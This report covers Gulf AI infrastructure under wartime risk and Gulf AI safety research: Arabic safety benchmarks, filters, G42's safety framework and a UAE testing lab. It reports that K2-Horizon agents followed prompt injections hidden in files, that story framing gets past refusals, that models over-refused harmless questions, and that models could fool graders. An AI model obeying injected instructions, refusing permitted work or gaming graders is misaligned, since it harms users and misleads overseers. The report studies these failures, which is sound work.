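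Building a data centre underground protects its chips better than it protects its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a 100 MW site in a mountain still needs large cooling equipment outside, where a drone can reach it. The UAE's mountains are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and east, and Ras Al Khaimah is closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, which leaves less time to intercept a missile.

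### What the war does to the cost

Before the war, the UAE's main advantage was speed. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimated that a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months from project approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 months in the United States. It also modelled the finances of such a site in ten countries, counting twelve years of operation and the site's remaining value afterwards. In the model, an American site was worth about $10 billion and an Emirati one 3.5% more.

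Speed is valuable in the model because most of the money goes on chips, which cost about the same everywhere, while a full site earns nearly $200 million a month. A six-month delay costs an American site $353 million, and a year's delay costs $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, less than a year's delay.

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, compared sites of the same size in the two countries and found similar total costs. It left out differences in how long it takes to connect a large site to the grid. Like the Carnegie result, this suggests that the UAE is not clearly cheaper without its head start.

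Phillips-Robins and colleagues then added the war in two scenarios.

| Scenario | Delay | Extra construction cost, excluding computing equipment | War insurance per year | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital spending | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of capital spending | 7.8% lower, sixth of ten countries |

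The short war reduces the Emirati site's value by 5.2 percentage points, or about $520 million. If a delay costs as much in the UAE as in the United States, the six-month delay accounts for about 3.5 of those points, which equals the entire pre-war lead. Insurance and construction account for the other 1.7.

A rough check gives a similar figure. At $2 billion for 100 MW, the top of Alexander's range, about $600 million would go on things other than computing equipment, so a 10% rise in that part would add $60 million. Insurance at 0.5% would be $10 million a year, or $120 million over twelve years. The total is $180 million, or 1.8% of the site's value, before allowing for tax or discounting later payments.

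The ranking is very sensitive to these assumptions. With the short war's insurance and construction costs, a delay of about three months is enough to erase the Emirati lead. Without those costs, it takes about six months. But a one-year delay in the United States drops it to fifth place, behind the pre-war UAE, and power and permits are already hard to get in many states.

Revenue matters more than any of this. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5%, so an Emirati site could close the gap in value with an American one by earning about 1% more revenue after a short war, or about 4.6% more after a prolonged one. Customers who demand a discount for the risk would widen the gap just as quickly.

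#### Insurance

The insurance assumption looks optimistic for wartime. Many ordinary commercial policies exclude damage from armed conflict. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured, while insurers reduced the amounts they would cover. If that is a yearly price, it is ten times the rate in the short-war scenario. At that rate, insuring a $2 billion site in full would cost $100 million a year, and twelve years of cover would cost more than the whole penalty in the prolonged-war scenario.

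Few owners would pay wartime premiums for twelve years or insure everything. An annual premium of 0.5% makes sense if, for example, a war occurs every twenty years and destroys one data centre in ten. Those assumptions may be fair for a dispersed and defended network, but they are harder to justify for a single campus beside an air base that Iran has already attacked.

Building insurance would also leave much of the loss uncovered. At the rate in the Carnegie model, a 100 MW AI site would lose about $1.3 billion in revenue if it stayed offline as long as the AWS sites had by mid-September.

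#### Construction delays

The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which builders use to import materials, and made it harder to recruit engineers. Just Security wrote in July that the war had "almost certainly" slowed construction, although satellite images showed work continuing at Stargate UAE.

The flagship Abu Dhabi campus is an early test of the six-month assumption. Counting from its unveiling in May 2025, 22 months would end in March 2027, and a six-month delay would push that to September. If the first 200 MW starts running early in 2027, the campus will have lost less time than the short-war scenario assumes. Other projects may lose more time because the state gives this one priority.

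### Is the Gulf a poor place for critical AI?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that data centres will become more tempting targets as they become more valuable, and that the United States should not depend heavily on the Gulf for them. Just Security similarly objects to putting critical infrastructure "on a geopolitical fault line". Events since March support them. Iran chose its targets partly because they were American, so the American tenants that make the Abu Dhabi campus commercially attractive also make it a target. The attacks also weaken the hope that AI deals would commit Washington to defending the Gulf, since the Gulf states came under fire in a war that Washington started.

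Alexander expects the region to remain prominent in AI despite the war because it still has capital, cheap energy and quick decision-making. Events have supported this view. Construction continued in Abu Dhabi, and HUMAIN says it is on schedule. In November OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government use of AI (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

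Continued investment is limited evidence that the risk is acceptable, because much of the money belongs to Gulf governments, which cannot relocate and have staked their reputations on these projects. An outside company committing its own money would be stronger evidence. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* that OpenAI had still not signed a lease on the campus. OpenAI told Reuters the same month that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure with the UAE. Its November agreements show that it wants to do business in Abu Dhabi, but selling AI services there costs it far less than filling a building with chips.

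Companies can probably treat the risk to inference as a financial cost. A company that runs copies of a model in several regions can send its users elsewhere when a site fails, and it loses little besides money. Insurance cannot replace a model or data set that exists only in the Gulf, or make up for losing a service that a government or hospital cannot go a day without. The attacks are a strong reason to keep a working copy of these outside the region.

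### What the attacks could mean for AI safety work

No public report describes a developer evacuating model weights from the Gulf or a safety team losing its work there. The consequences for AI safety must therefore be inferred, mostly from what happened to AWS and its customers.

Monitoring could lapse during an attack. Developers monitor use of their models with programs that screen requests and logs that let investigators trace misuse over weeks. If a developer moves users to another region but the monitoring depends on the damaged site, the model could run without it. Kong lost part of its telemetry, the data that shows how its systems are behaving, and recovered it about 30 hours after the first strike. Logs stored only in a destroyed zone would be lost permanently. Developers can avoid this by copying logs abroad, but customers who chose a Gulf site to keep their data under local law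 may object.

Physical control of model weights is a bigger worry. During an evacuation, the operator's staff leave, and firefighters, soldiers and repair crews come in. Cutting the power may disable cameras and electronic locks. It erases the copy of a model in the chips' working memory, but not the copies on storage drives. The March fire showed that local authorities can, for good reasons, take control of an American company's building in an emergency.

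The best protection for model weights is to encrypt the drives and keep the keys in another country, where staff can withdraw them within minutes. The data on a stolen drive would then be unusable. This works only if the developer set it up before the attack and the backup site is as secure as the one it replaces. Neither OpenAI nor G42 is known to have published an evacuation plan for weights at Stargate UAE.

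A strike would also make it harder to account for chips. An operator could report working chips as destroyed and sell them, and an inspector would have to count wreckage to find out. Spreading the campus over many sites would give the small American export control staff in the UAE more places to visit, and the operators would have good military reasons to keep some sites secret.

Safety research would probably suffer indirectly as well. A developer that suddenly lost a large site would have fewer chips and would be tempted to serve paying customers before running safety tests. Researchers could resume a long evaluation if they had stored a saved copy abroad, but if they had kept everything in one region, as some AWS customers in Bahrain did, they would have to start again.

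## What AI safety research is done in the Gulf

Most of the Gulf's published AI safety research is about whether a language model refuses harmful requests, and whether it still refuses when the request is in Arabic. The two most prominent institutions, MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and QCRI in Doha, work mainly on models they built themselves.

### The Gulf's own models

MBZUAI released the two largest Gulf models in November 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI trained them from scratch, then worked with the American chip company Cerebras to train them further on Arabic and make Jais 3. *Jais 3* (2026) compares the result with the other Gulf model families on ArabicMMLU, a set of exam questions in Arabic.

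| Family | Developer | Recent version | Starting point | ArabicMMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | MBZUAI | K2-Horizon (November 2026) | Trained from scratch | Not reported |
| Jais | MBZUAI and partners | Jais 3 (November 2026) | K2-Horizon | 89% |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-H1-Arabic (2026) | The institute's own Falcon-H1 | 74% (Falcon-H1, 34 billion parameters) |
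| ALLaM | SDAIA, now HUMAIN | ALLaM 34B (2025) | Early versions used Meta's Llama 2 | 71% (an older model with 7 billion parameters) |
| Fanar | QCRI | Fanar 2.0 (March 2026) | Google's Gemma 3 | 66% |

The ranking is plausible, even though the Jais team tested its competitors' models as well as its own and the ALLaM score is for a much smaller model than the one HUMAIN offers the public. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, so the best Gulf model is close to the leading American ones on Arabic exam questions.

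The gap is wider on hard science. K2-Horizon scored 32% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 41%. On CritPt, which tests research-level physics, K2-Horizon scored 9% and the American models scored 17% to 23%. K2-Horizon did better at office work with software tools, where it beat two versions of GPT-5.6 on one test. By November, the makers of these American models all had better ones, so K2-Horizon is further from the frontier than the scores suggest.

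The first K2 Think started from the weights of a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. K2-Horizon does not use Chinese weights, but its developers used two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to generate most of the examples for its final fine-tuning. K2-Horizon therefore learned some of its behavior from Chinese models, and Jais 3 inherited that behavior.

QCRI makes the strongest claim to independence. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform with "no dependency on external AI providers". The platform's main language model began as Google's Gemma, so the claim doesn't hold for the model's origin. QCRI can still run the model independently, because Google cannot take back weights that QCRI has already downloaded.

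### Testing refusals in Arabic

The Gulf's best-known contribution to safeguards research is Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 questions that a responsible model should decline. MBZUAI researchers helped write it in 2023, and MBZUAI used it to train the first Jais. The test is now too easy to be informative, and K2-Horizon gets a perfect score on it.

Ashraf, Wang and three co-authors built an Arabic successor, *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024). About 2,700 of its roughly 5,800 prompts came from a Chinese version of Do-Not-Answer, which native speakers translated into English and then Arabic, changing details such as names (Haoran became Omar). Twenty-two native Arabic speakers wrote the other 3,100, which cover risks particular to the Arab world. The researchers concluded that models were much easier to lead into harmful answers in Arabic than in English.

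Other MBZUAI researchers later disputed part of that conclusion. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that they repeated the test with the same AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then read a random sample of the answers and found that the judge had marked many harmless ones as unsafe. They reworded one question in the judge's instructions and used the new version. The correction may well be right, but the Jais team was grading its own model, and the change was likely to raise its score.

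QCRI's AraSafe uses no translated prompts. Hamdy Mubarak and his colleagues collected 12,141 prompts that people had typed into a web interface, and two annotators labelled each one. They found 1,254 harmful prompts. In the Jais 3 tests, most models with at least 7 billion parameters refused 88% to 96% of these, so the test hardly distinguishes good models from mediocre ones.

Models give fewer safe answers on harder tests. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) tested seven models with 801 human-written prompts and eight attack strategies, such as disguising the purpose of a request. The best model gave safe answers 68% of the time. A model that refuses a direct question in Arabic may still answer it when it is presented as part of a story.

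Model rankings on Arabic safety tests also depend on which AI system grades the answers. *SalamahBench* (2026) tested Arabic models on more than 8,000 prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects, and the ranking changed when the researchers switched graders. A lead of two or three points on an Arabic safety test therefore means little unless it appears with several graders.

A model that refused everything would get an excellent safety score, so developers also have to count wrongly refused requests. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the previous K2 model refused almost nine in ten harmless questions that sound dangerous, for a score of 0.11. K2-Horizon is more helpful, but it still refuses about half of the hardest harmless questions and resists jailbreaks less well (0.918 against 0.967). Both models have the same average chat safety score, 0.901, so the average does not show this tradeoff.

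### Why English safeguards fail in Arabic

Moderation filters screen the questions people ask a model and the answers it gives, and developers train most of them on English. Arabic makes up about 0.5% of the web, so the filters' training data contains little of it. Arabic also builds hundreds of word forms from a single root, and its dialects have no standard spelling.

The word *afya* means health in the Gulf, where people thank a worker by wishing him *afya*, but it means fire in Morocco. A Moroccan who asks how to start an *afya* in a neighbour's shop is asking how to commit arson, but a filter trained only on standard Arabic may classify this as a question about health. If its developers correct it with Moroccan examples alone, it may start flagging a polite Gulf thank-you as a threat. Many young people would type the word as *3afya*, in Latin letters with a digit for the sound that English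 lacks, and that form may be missing from a filter's training data.

QCRI researchers measured how much accuracy filters lose. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, translated five public safety tests into Arabic and ran existing filters on both versions. They scored each filter by F1, which combines the share of harmful answers that the filter catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

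F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If, in both languages, nine in ten of a filter's alarms are correct, its F1 score in each language determines the share of harmful answers it catches.

| Filter | F1 in English | F1 in Arabic | Caught per 100 harmful English answers | Caught per 100 harmful Arabic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 0.85 | 0.29 | 81 | 17 |
| WildGuard | 0.86 | 0.57 | 82 | 42 |
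| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 74 | 66 |
| FanarGuard (2 billion parameters) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 79 | 75 |

On this assumption, a company that relied on WildGuard would catch about four in five harmful answers in English and fewer than half in Arabic. The test text was machine-translated, mostly into standard Arabic, so WildGuard probably catches even fewer in dialects.

FanarGuard does well because QCRI trained it on both Arabic and English. The team collected public examples of safe and harmful answers and had a panel of AI models grade them from 1 to 5. They used Google Translate for the translations because language models often refused to translate the harmful answers. After balancing the grades, they had about 468,000 question-and-answer pairs for safety. Training the largest version took 71 hours on a single Nvidia H200.

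Arabic training data solves much of the problem, and it need not come from the Gulf. PolyGuard, a filter that researchers outside the Gulf trained on 17 languages, scored 0.83 in Arabic, slightly higher than FanarGuard. FanarGuard differs in giving a second score for whether an answer suits Arab culture.

### Models that act

Language models increasingly work as agents that run programs, open files and browse the web on a user's behalf. *K2-Horizon* contains the most useful Gulf study of how reliably models refuse harmful requests in this setting. The MBZUAI team gave the model and three Chinese models the same 311 tasks in sealed test environments. Of these tasks, 254 were malicious and 57 were ordinary work. An AI judge read the whole record of each task, including every command the model ran, and graded the harm from 0 to 3. Human reviewers graded the 20 tasks that, over several rounds,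 led the model towards harm.

K2-Horizon refused 97.6% of plainly harmful requests in conversation, but only 58% of direct malicious requests when it could take actions. It refused 23% of requests to run malicious code. The team attributes the lower rates to the model recognising the vocabulary of an attack but not the meaning of its own actions.

K2-Horizon's worst results came from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads while doing a legitimate job. K2-Horizon gave the attacker real help in 25 of 40 such tasks. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 24 each, and GLM-5.2, the safest of the four, in 18. The team ran each task only once, so the small gaps between models could be chance, but the gap between talking and acting is too large for that. That gap also appeared at every size of K2-Horizon, so training a bigger model the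 same way would probably not close it.

The team therefore advised against letting any K2-Horizon model work unattended or with broad powers. MBZUAI has reported its models' failures before. *K2-Think* (2025) lists the model's weaknesses in recognising cyber and physical risks, and its tendency to reveal the hidden instructions that steer it.

### Models that admit ignorance

A model that invents facts can do harm even without a malicious user. Aisha Alansari and Hamzah Luqman, of King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia, built HalluScore to test whether models invent facts in Arabic. Of its 621 questions, 266 rest on a false or unanswerable premise that the model should reject. The largest Jais 3 model scored 71%, compared with 42% for Fanar and 72% for Claude Sonnet 5.

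The Jais 3 team also asked models 1,000 factual questions in Arabic and counted wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance. When the largest Jais 3 model failed to answer correctly, it admitted that it did not know 77% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The team presents this as a strength but notes that Jais 3 knows much less.

The published scores can be turned back into approximate numbers of answers, which show how much that caveat matters.

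| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 (375 billion parameters) | 54 | 220 | 726 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 722 | 274 | 4 |

Jais 3 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, but when it did answer, it was wrong about 80% of the time, compared with about 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its answers to obscure questions are therefore less reliable, even though it is much better at declining to answer. This caution almost disappears at the low reasoning setting, where the model admits ignorance on under 3% of the questions it fails to answer correctly. The team did not determine which part of the training produced the behaviour.

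### Dangerous capabilities, alignment and governance

Gulf research on dangerous capabilities is mostly about hacking. Researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi and colleagues in New York created NYU CTF Bench (2024), a set of 200 hacking puzzles for testing AI agents. The same year, the Technology Innovation Institute produced CyberMetric, a set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The puzzles are better evidence of danger, because a model can answer questions about an attack without being able to carry one out.

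MBZUAI left the gravest risks out of its K2-Horizon tests. The paper puts help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of scope, along with deception and persuasion. This is a real omission for a model with published weights, because MBZUAI cannot recall the copies. The extra danger is probably small for now, since stronger models with published weights, such as GLM-5.2, were already available. It will grow if MBZUAI catches up with them, and the university would need to run these tests before a release, not after. (G42 has a safety framework of its own, but the K2-Horizon team did not report any tests under it.)

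The Gulf's most valuable contribution to alignment and interpretability may be material for other people's research. MBZUAI published 380 saved versions of the K2-Horizon models from every stage of training, along with 21.6 terabytes of training data and the logs. Researchers anywhere can find the point at which a model began to refuse requests or cheat, and look up the data it was training on at the time. The developers of frontier models do not publish anything comparable. The K2-Horizon team also checked whether the model had solved the programming tasks it passed or had fooled the grader.

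KAUST and HUMAIN have contributed more to building Arabic models than to testing their safety. KAUST helped universities in Shenzhen make AceGPT, an Arabic model adapted to local values. The *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* calls AceGPT's safety questionable because nobody had tested it thoroughly. *ALLaM* (2024) warns that the ALLaM model could repeat toxic material from its training data, and tells anyone building on it to run their own safety tests.

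HUMAIN Chat, the public service that runs on ALLaM, is closed, so outsiders can examine it only by typing questions. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) entered 23 prompts five times each and had three American models grade the 115 answers. Nacar judged the system ready for use, but the prompts also covered dialects, arithmetic and creative writing, so too few can have dealt with safety to support that verdict.

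These technical papers include hardly any governance research. The closest topic they cover is the choice of which values to build into a model, which Fatehkia and colleagues treat as half of the alignment problem. That choice is also the most disputed part of their work.

### Cultural safety or censorship?

The FanarGuard paper illustrates cultural safety with a question about whether it is all right to eat frog meat. A typical model answers that frog is safe and a delicacy. An ordinary filter accepts this answer, even though it ignores the dietary rules that many Muslims follow. Few people would consider it censorship for an Arabic assistant to mention those rules.

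The other topics on the list are more contentious and include apostasy, blasphemy laws, male guardianship, secularism, Islamic government and homosexuality. QCRI drew the themes from answers that users of its Fanar chat service had flagged as inconsistent with Arab norms, then broadened them. To produce training examples, the team told AI models to answer in an "aligned" style that respected Arab and Middle Eastern traditions and an "unaligned" style that followed Western liberal values, including freedom of expression and gender equality.

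AI judges then scored the answers, with instructions to give the lowest mark to any answer that "supports or promotes views that conflict with core cultural or religious values". On a literal reading, a kind answer telling a gay teenager that there is nothing wrong with him could get that mark. For each answer, the team used the strictest judge's cultural score but averaged the judges' safety scores. The judges also had to consider Arab culture and Islamic values when scoring safety, so the safety score, which looks universal, is partly cultural as well.

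QCRI hired three annotators with doctorates in the social sciences, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, to rate 1,448 answers as a check on the filter. Answers from general models counted as misaligned 30% to 37% of the time, and those from Fanar and ALLaM about 20%. Fatehkia and colleagues report that FanarGuard matched the annotators' ratings more closely than the annotators matched one another's. That is true of its average error (0.79 points against 0.80), but not of the correlation-based measure of agreement (0.54 against 0.64). The comparison also favours the filter, because FanarGuard was compared with the average of three people and each annotator with the average of only two, which is a noisier target.

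The annotators disagreed most about inherently debatable questions, such as criticism of religion. Their disagreement is a problem for the idea of a single Arab norm. The team deliberately ignored differences between Arab societies, and its method gives little weight to dissenters within them. In its defence, a company can set its own threshold for the cultural score or leave it out. But in Fanar 2.0 the operator makes that choice, and FanarGuard checks both inputs and outputs.

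FanarGuard's topics concern religion and family more than rulers, while MBZUAI's tests are more political. One of its tests for K2-Horizon, *UAE Safety*, contains hostile requests about Emirati government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and infrastructure, and counts every refusal as a success. K2-Horizon refused 199 of 200, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 192. The MBZUAI team suggests the Chinese models missed some harms because they lacked regional knowledge.

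The dispute over this test therefore depends on about eight prompts that each Chinese model answered. Refusing them was ordinary safety if they were requests for a royal's home address or a forged decree, but censorship if they were requests for an account of a ruler's business interests. The paper does not quote the prompts, and publishing them would largely settle the dispute.

Another test, *UAE Controversial*, uses leading questions and rewards balanced answers over refusals. K2-Horizon refused 12% of the questions and gave completely neutral answers to 71%. The older K2-V2 scored higher overall, partly because it refused 29.5% of the questions and a refusal automatically passes as balanced.

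The Jais 3 team used the regional part of the *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, which covers political repression, human rights and contested history. Its judge marked each answer to a controversial question twice, once from a government's point of view and once from the opposition's. A refusal or a balanced answer counted as safe from both points of view.

| Model | Safe from the government's view | Safe from the opposition's view |
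|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 (375 billion parameters) | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Falcon-H1 (34 billion) | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| Fanar 2 (27 billion) | 75.1% | 94.4% |
| ALLaM (7 billion) | 61.1% | 63.7% |

Every model in the study offended the government's side more often. None did well in the first column and badly in the second, as a model that repeated official propaganda would. This is fairly good evidence that Gulf developers have not trained their models to praise governments.

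Jais 3's nearly perfect scores could reflect either careful balance or avoidance. A model would also score 100% in both columns if it declined every question about political prisoners or described a documented arrest as a matter of opinion. A better test would use the same factual questions about rulers in the Gulf and elsewhere, in Arabic and English, and count refusals and missing facts. Outsiders can run this test on Jais 3, K2-Horizon and Falcon because their weights are public. HUMAIN Chat's users can see only the answers that HUMAIN allows.

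### The Gulf's share of safety research

No standard count of AI safety research by region exists, so any estimate of the Gulf's share depends on the method. One method is to look at which tests researchers use. The papers on K2-Horizon, Jais 3 and FanarGuard name about 20 English-language safety tests between them, and only one, Do-Not-Answer, clearly came from the Gulf. That is about 5%, which probably overstates the Gulf's share because researchers tend to use their own colleagues' work.

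A fairer method would count the safety papers at the main machine-learning and language conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL, and divide the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The Gulf's share would probably be between 1% and 3%, a judgement based on how few groups are active there and how much larger the American, British and Chinese ones are. Its share of Arabic safety research would be far higher. Some researchers also work on several of the region's projects. Preslav Nakov of MBZUAI is an author of the 2024 Arabic dataset and of Jais 3, and Mubarak worked on both AraSafe and Fanar. If a few of these people left, the region would lose much of its expertise.

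The largest gap is direct work with frontier models. The K2-Horizon team used GPT-5.6 Terra to grade chat answers but compared its model's safety only with that of Chinese models and the model's predecessor. Jais 3's developers tested three closed American models on Arabic and factual knowledge but left them out of their safety comparison. None of these papers reports access to a frontier model's weights, or to a version without refusal training.

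More chips would not give Gulf researchers that access. QCRI built all of Fanar 2.0 on 256 H100s, which need about a third of a megawatt, and trained its filter on one chip at a time. With the computing power they already have, Gulf researchers could do far more safety work on models with published weights.

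## Safety commitments, national testing bodies and state surveillance

MBZUAI left biological and chemical weapons out of its tests of K2-Horizon, but two other Abu Dhabi organisations had already publicly promised to manage such risks. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute were among the 16 developers that accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

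Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to set out the thresholds at which the signatory would consider a risk "intolerable". Each signatory also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them.

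G42, a commercial company, published its framework on 6 February 2025, just before the deadline. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, made the same promise but has published no framework, according to METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is an American non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The institute's Falcon models are not at the frontier, but G42 published a framework even though its models aren't either.

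HUMAIN has not signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government last added signatories to its page for the commitments in February 2025, three months before PIF launched the company. No public record shows that HUMAIN has since written a safety framework of its own.

### How G42's framework works

G42's framework sets thresholds for biological and cyber threats. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory knowledge of biology develop a biological weapon, or make it easier to design new ones that are far more damaging. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes both definitions, and neither contains a number.

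G42's framework does not yet set a threshold for models that act on their own. METR's extracts from the framework, which is the binding text, name only biology and cyber. G42's summary page calls autonomous operation and manipulation "potential future additions", although the company's press release (G42, 2025) lists "autonomous decision-making risks" among the thresholds.

G42 checks a model in stages:

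1. It runs public and in-house benchmarks on the dangerous subject. If the model scores lower than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below it too.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, G42 tests the model in depth. Testers fine-tune it, give it tools and try to overcome its refusals, so that they see what it can do and not only what it agrees to do. They may test an Arabic or Hindi model in its own language.
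3. If the model has reached the threshold, G42 must apply stronger safeguards and define a higher threshold for the next model.
4. If it can't make the product safe enough to release, it must restrict deployment. If it can't protect the weights well enough, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

The shortcut in the first stage is reasonable for a company whose models are less capable than the leading ones. If a G42 model scored 60% on a biology benchmark and an older American model, already cleared by its developer, scored 65%, months of laboratory trials would probably add little. But a general benchmark can miss the abilities of a model trained for one narrow purpose, such as designing proteins, and G42 warns that there is less research on evaluating biological design tools. There are also fewer cleared models to compare against at the highest levels of ability.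 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections in 2025, so G42 could not use it as the comparison for a model of similar ability.

The safeguards come in two sets of four levels. Deployment levels cover misuse of a product, and security levels cover theft of the weights.

| Level | Deployment: who should fail to misuse the model | Security: who should fail to steal it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special measures | No special measures, and release of the weights is possible |
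| 2 | A determined individual seeking weapons advice or automated cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups, with theft "highly unlikely" |
| 3 | Sophisticated attackers | Concerted attempts backed by state programmes |
| 4 | Concerted attempts backed by state programmes | Concerted attempts backed by state programmes |

G42's security levels 3 and 4 have almost the same goal, so they must differ in their measures. Its summary lists encryption and multi-person approval for access at level 3, but only "maximum security measures" at level 4. Level 2 also has an ambitious goal, to make theft by a state-sponsored group highly unlikely. That is close to the fourth of RAND's five levels, which would be hard to reach with only the access controls and simulated attacks that G42 lists.

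The deployment levels in G42's framework assume that nobody outside the company has a model's weights. G42 helped develop K2 Think, whose weights are public, but publishing the weights of a model that needed level 2 protection would defeat the framework's purpose.

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board reviews the risk assessments and investigates breaches. Its members are the company's top lawyer, the manager in charge of technology risk and the two executives who lead its work on responsible AI. The board escalates serious breaches to G42's executive committee, which also approves changes to the framework. Andrew Jackson, who led the board when G42 announced it, was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 subsidiary that built the company's safety tests. Inception also develops models, so Jackson was running a business that the board was meant to oversee.

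### How it compares with other frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve developers' frontier safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). G42 came third with 24%, against a median of 18%.

| Developer | Severe risks with thresholds | If safeguards are not good enough | Score |
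|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Interim measures, then withdrawing the model or deleting its weights | 34% |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | No release, and a halt to development at the highest level | 33% |
| G42 | Biological weapons; cyberattacks | Restricted release or a pause in development | 24% |
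| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | No release, and a halt to development at the highest level | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | The four weapon types; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control | Release waits for an approved safety case | 20% |

These are the versions in force in 2025. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause on its own, and explained why at length.

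G42's rank depends heavily on governance, one of four equally weighted categories. It scored 38% on governance, with high marks for its management committee, promised external audits and anonymous reporting of breaches. It averaged about 20% on the other three categories, which alone would put it fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Its thresholds were vague, it made little commitment to sharing test results, and it scored only 2% on showing that a capable model would not act against its operators' wishes.

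There are two reasons to discount the governance score. First, the scorers' own organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. METR also helped. Second, Stelling and colleagues point out that companies away from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious promises easier to make. They graded only the documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also grades what developers do, but none of the nine companies it covered was from the Gulf.

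### What G42 has carried out

G42 planned to set up its governance in the first six months, add monitoring and attack exercises in the next six, and then move to continuous improvement. The last phase began in February 2026.

| Promise | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governance board | Members named in February 2025; no published decisions |
| Annual external review, first due by February 2026 | No published review |
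| Annual transparency report, first due by February 2026 | No published report |
| X-Risks Leaderboard | Announced as launched in February 2025; no known published results for G42's own recent models |

The reviews may have taken place in private, since G42 promised to have them done but did not explicitly promise to publish them. The transparency report, however, has to be public to provide transparency. Cabral reported in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation* that G42 would produce both internal and public versions, so an internal version alone would not meet that promise.

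The leaderboard was the most concrete commitment. G42 described it as an open platform that measures models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Its scores can compare how much models know about a dangerous subject, but they don't measure how much a model helps a beginner, which is what the biological threshold concerns. Even so, the leaderboard covers the subjects missing from MBZUAI's tests, and G42 and MBZUAI, which are in the same city, could have worked together to test for both.

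G42 has kept up some contact with foreign safety specialists. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a G42 employee among its contributors. This is a small sign of interest, but it does not show whether the company follows its own rules.

### The UAE's testing laboratory

In May 2026 the UAE opened the National AI Test and Validation Lab, which tests and certifies AI products. The Cyber Security Council, a government body, is in charge of the lab. Cisco supplies the network and computing equipment, which uses Nvidia GPUs. Open Innovation AI, a software company, supplies much of the testing platform. Emircom, a telecoms contractor, is a partner.

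The laboratory tests six things, according to TahawulTech's *UAE CSC, Cisco and Open Innovation AI set up National AI Test*:

- whether the model is robust and safe;
- whether attackers can manipulate it with hidden instructions or get round its refusals;
- whether it leaks private data;
- whether anyone has tampered with the model or its weights;
- what an agent might do with the tools it controls;
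- whether the system complies with Emirati rules on AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity.

The UAE's national AI testing lab also uses foreign standards, including the US government's AI risk management framework and OWASP's lists of common weaknesses in language models. Systems that pass receive a national certification mark. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first national lab to test and certify AI systems* lists government, energy, health care and banking among the intended users, along with Emirati developers who want the mark before they start selling.

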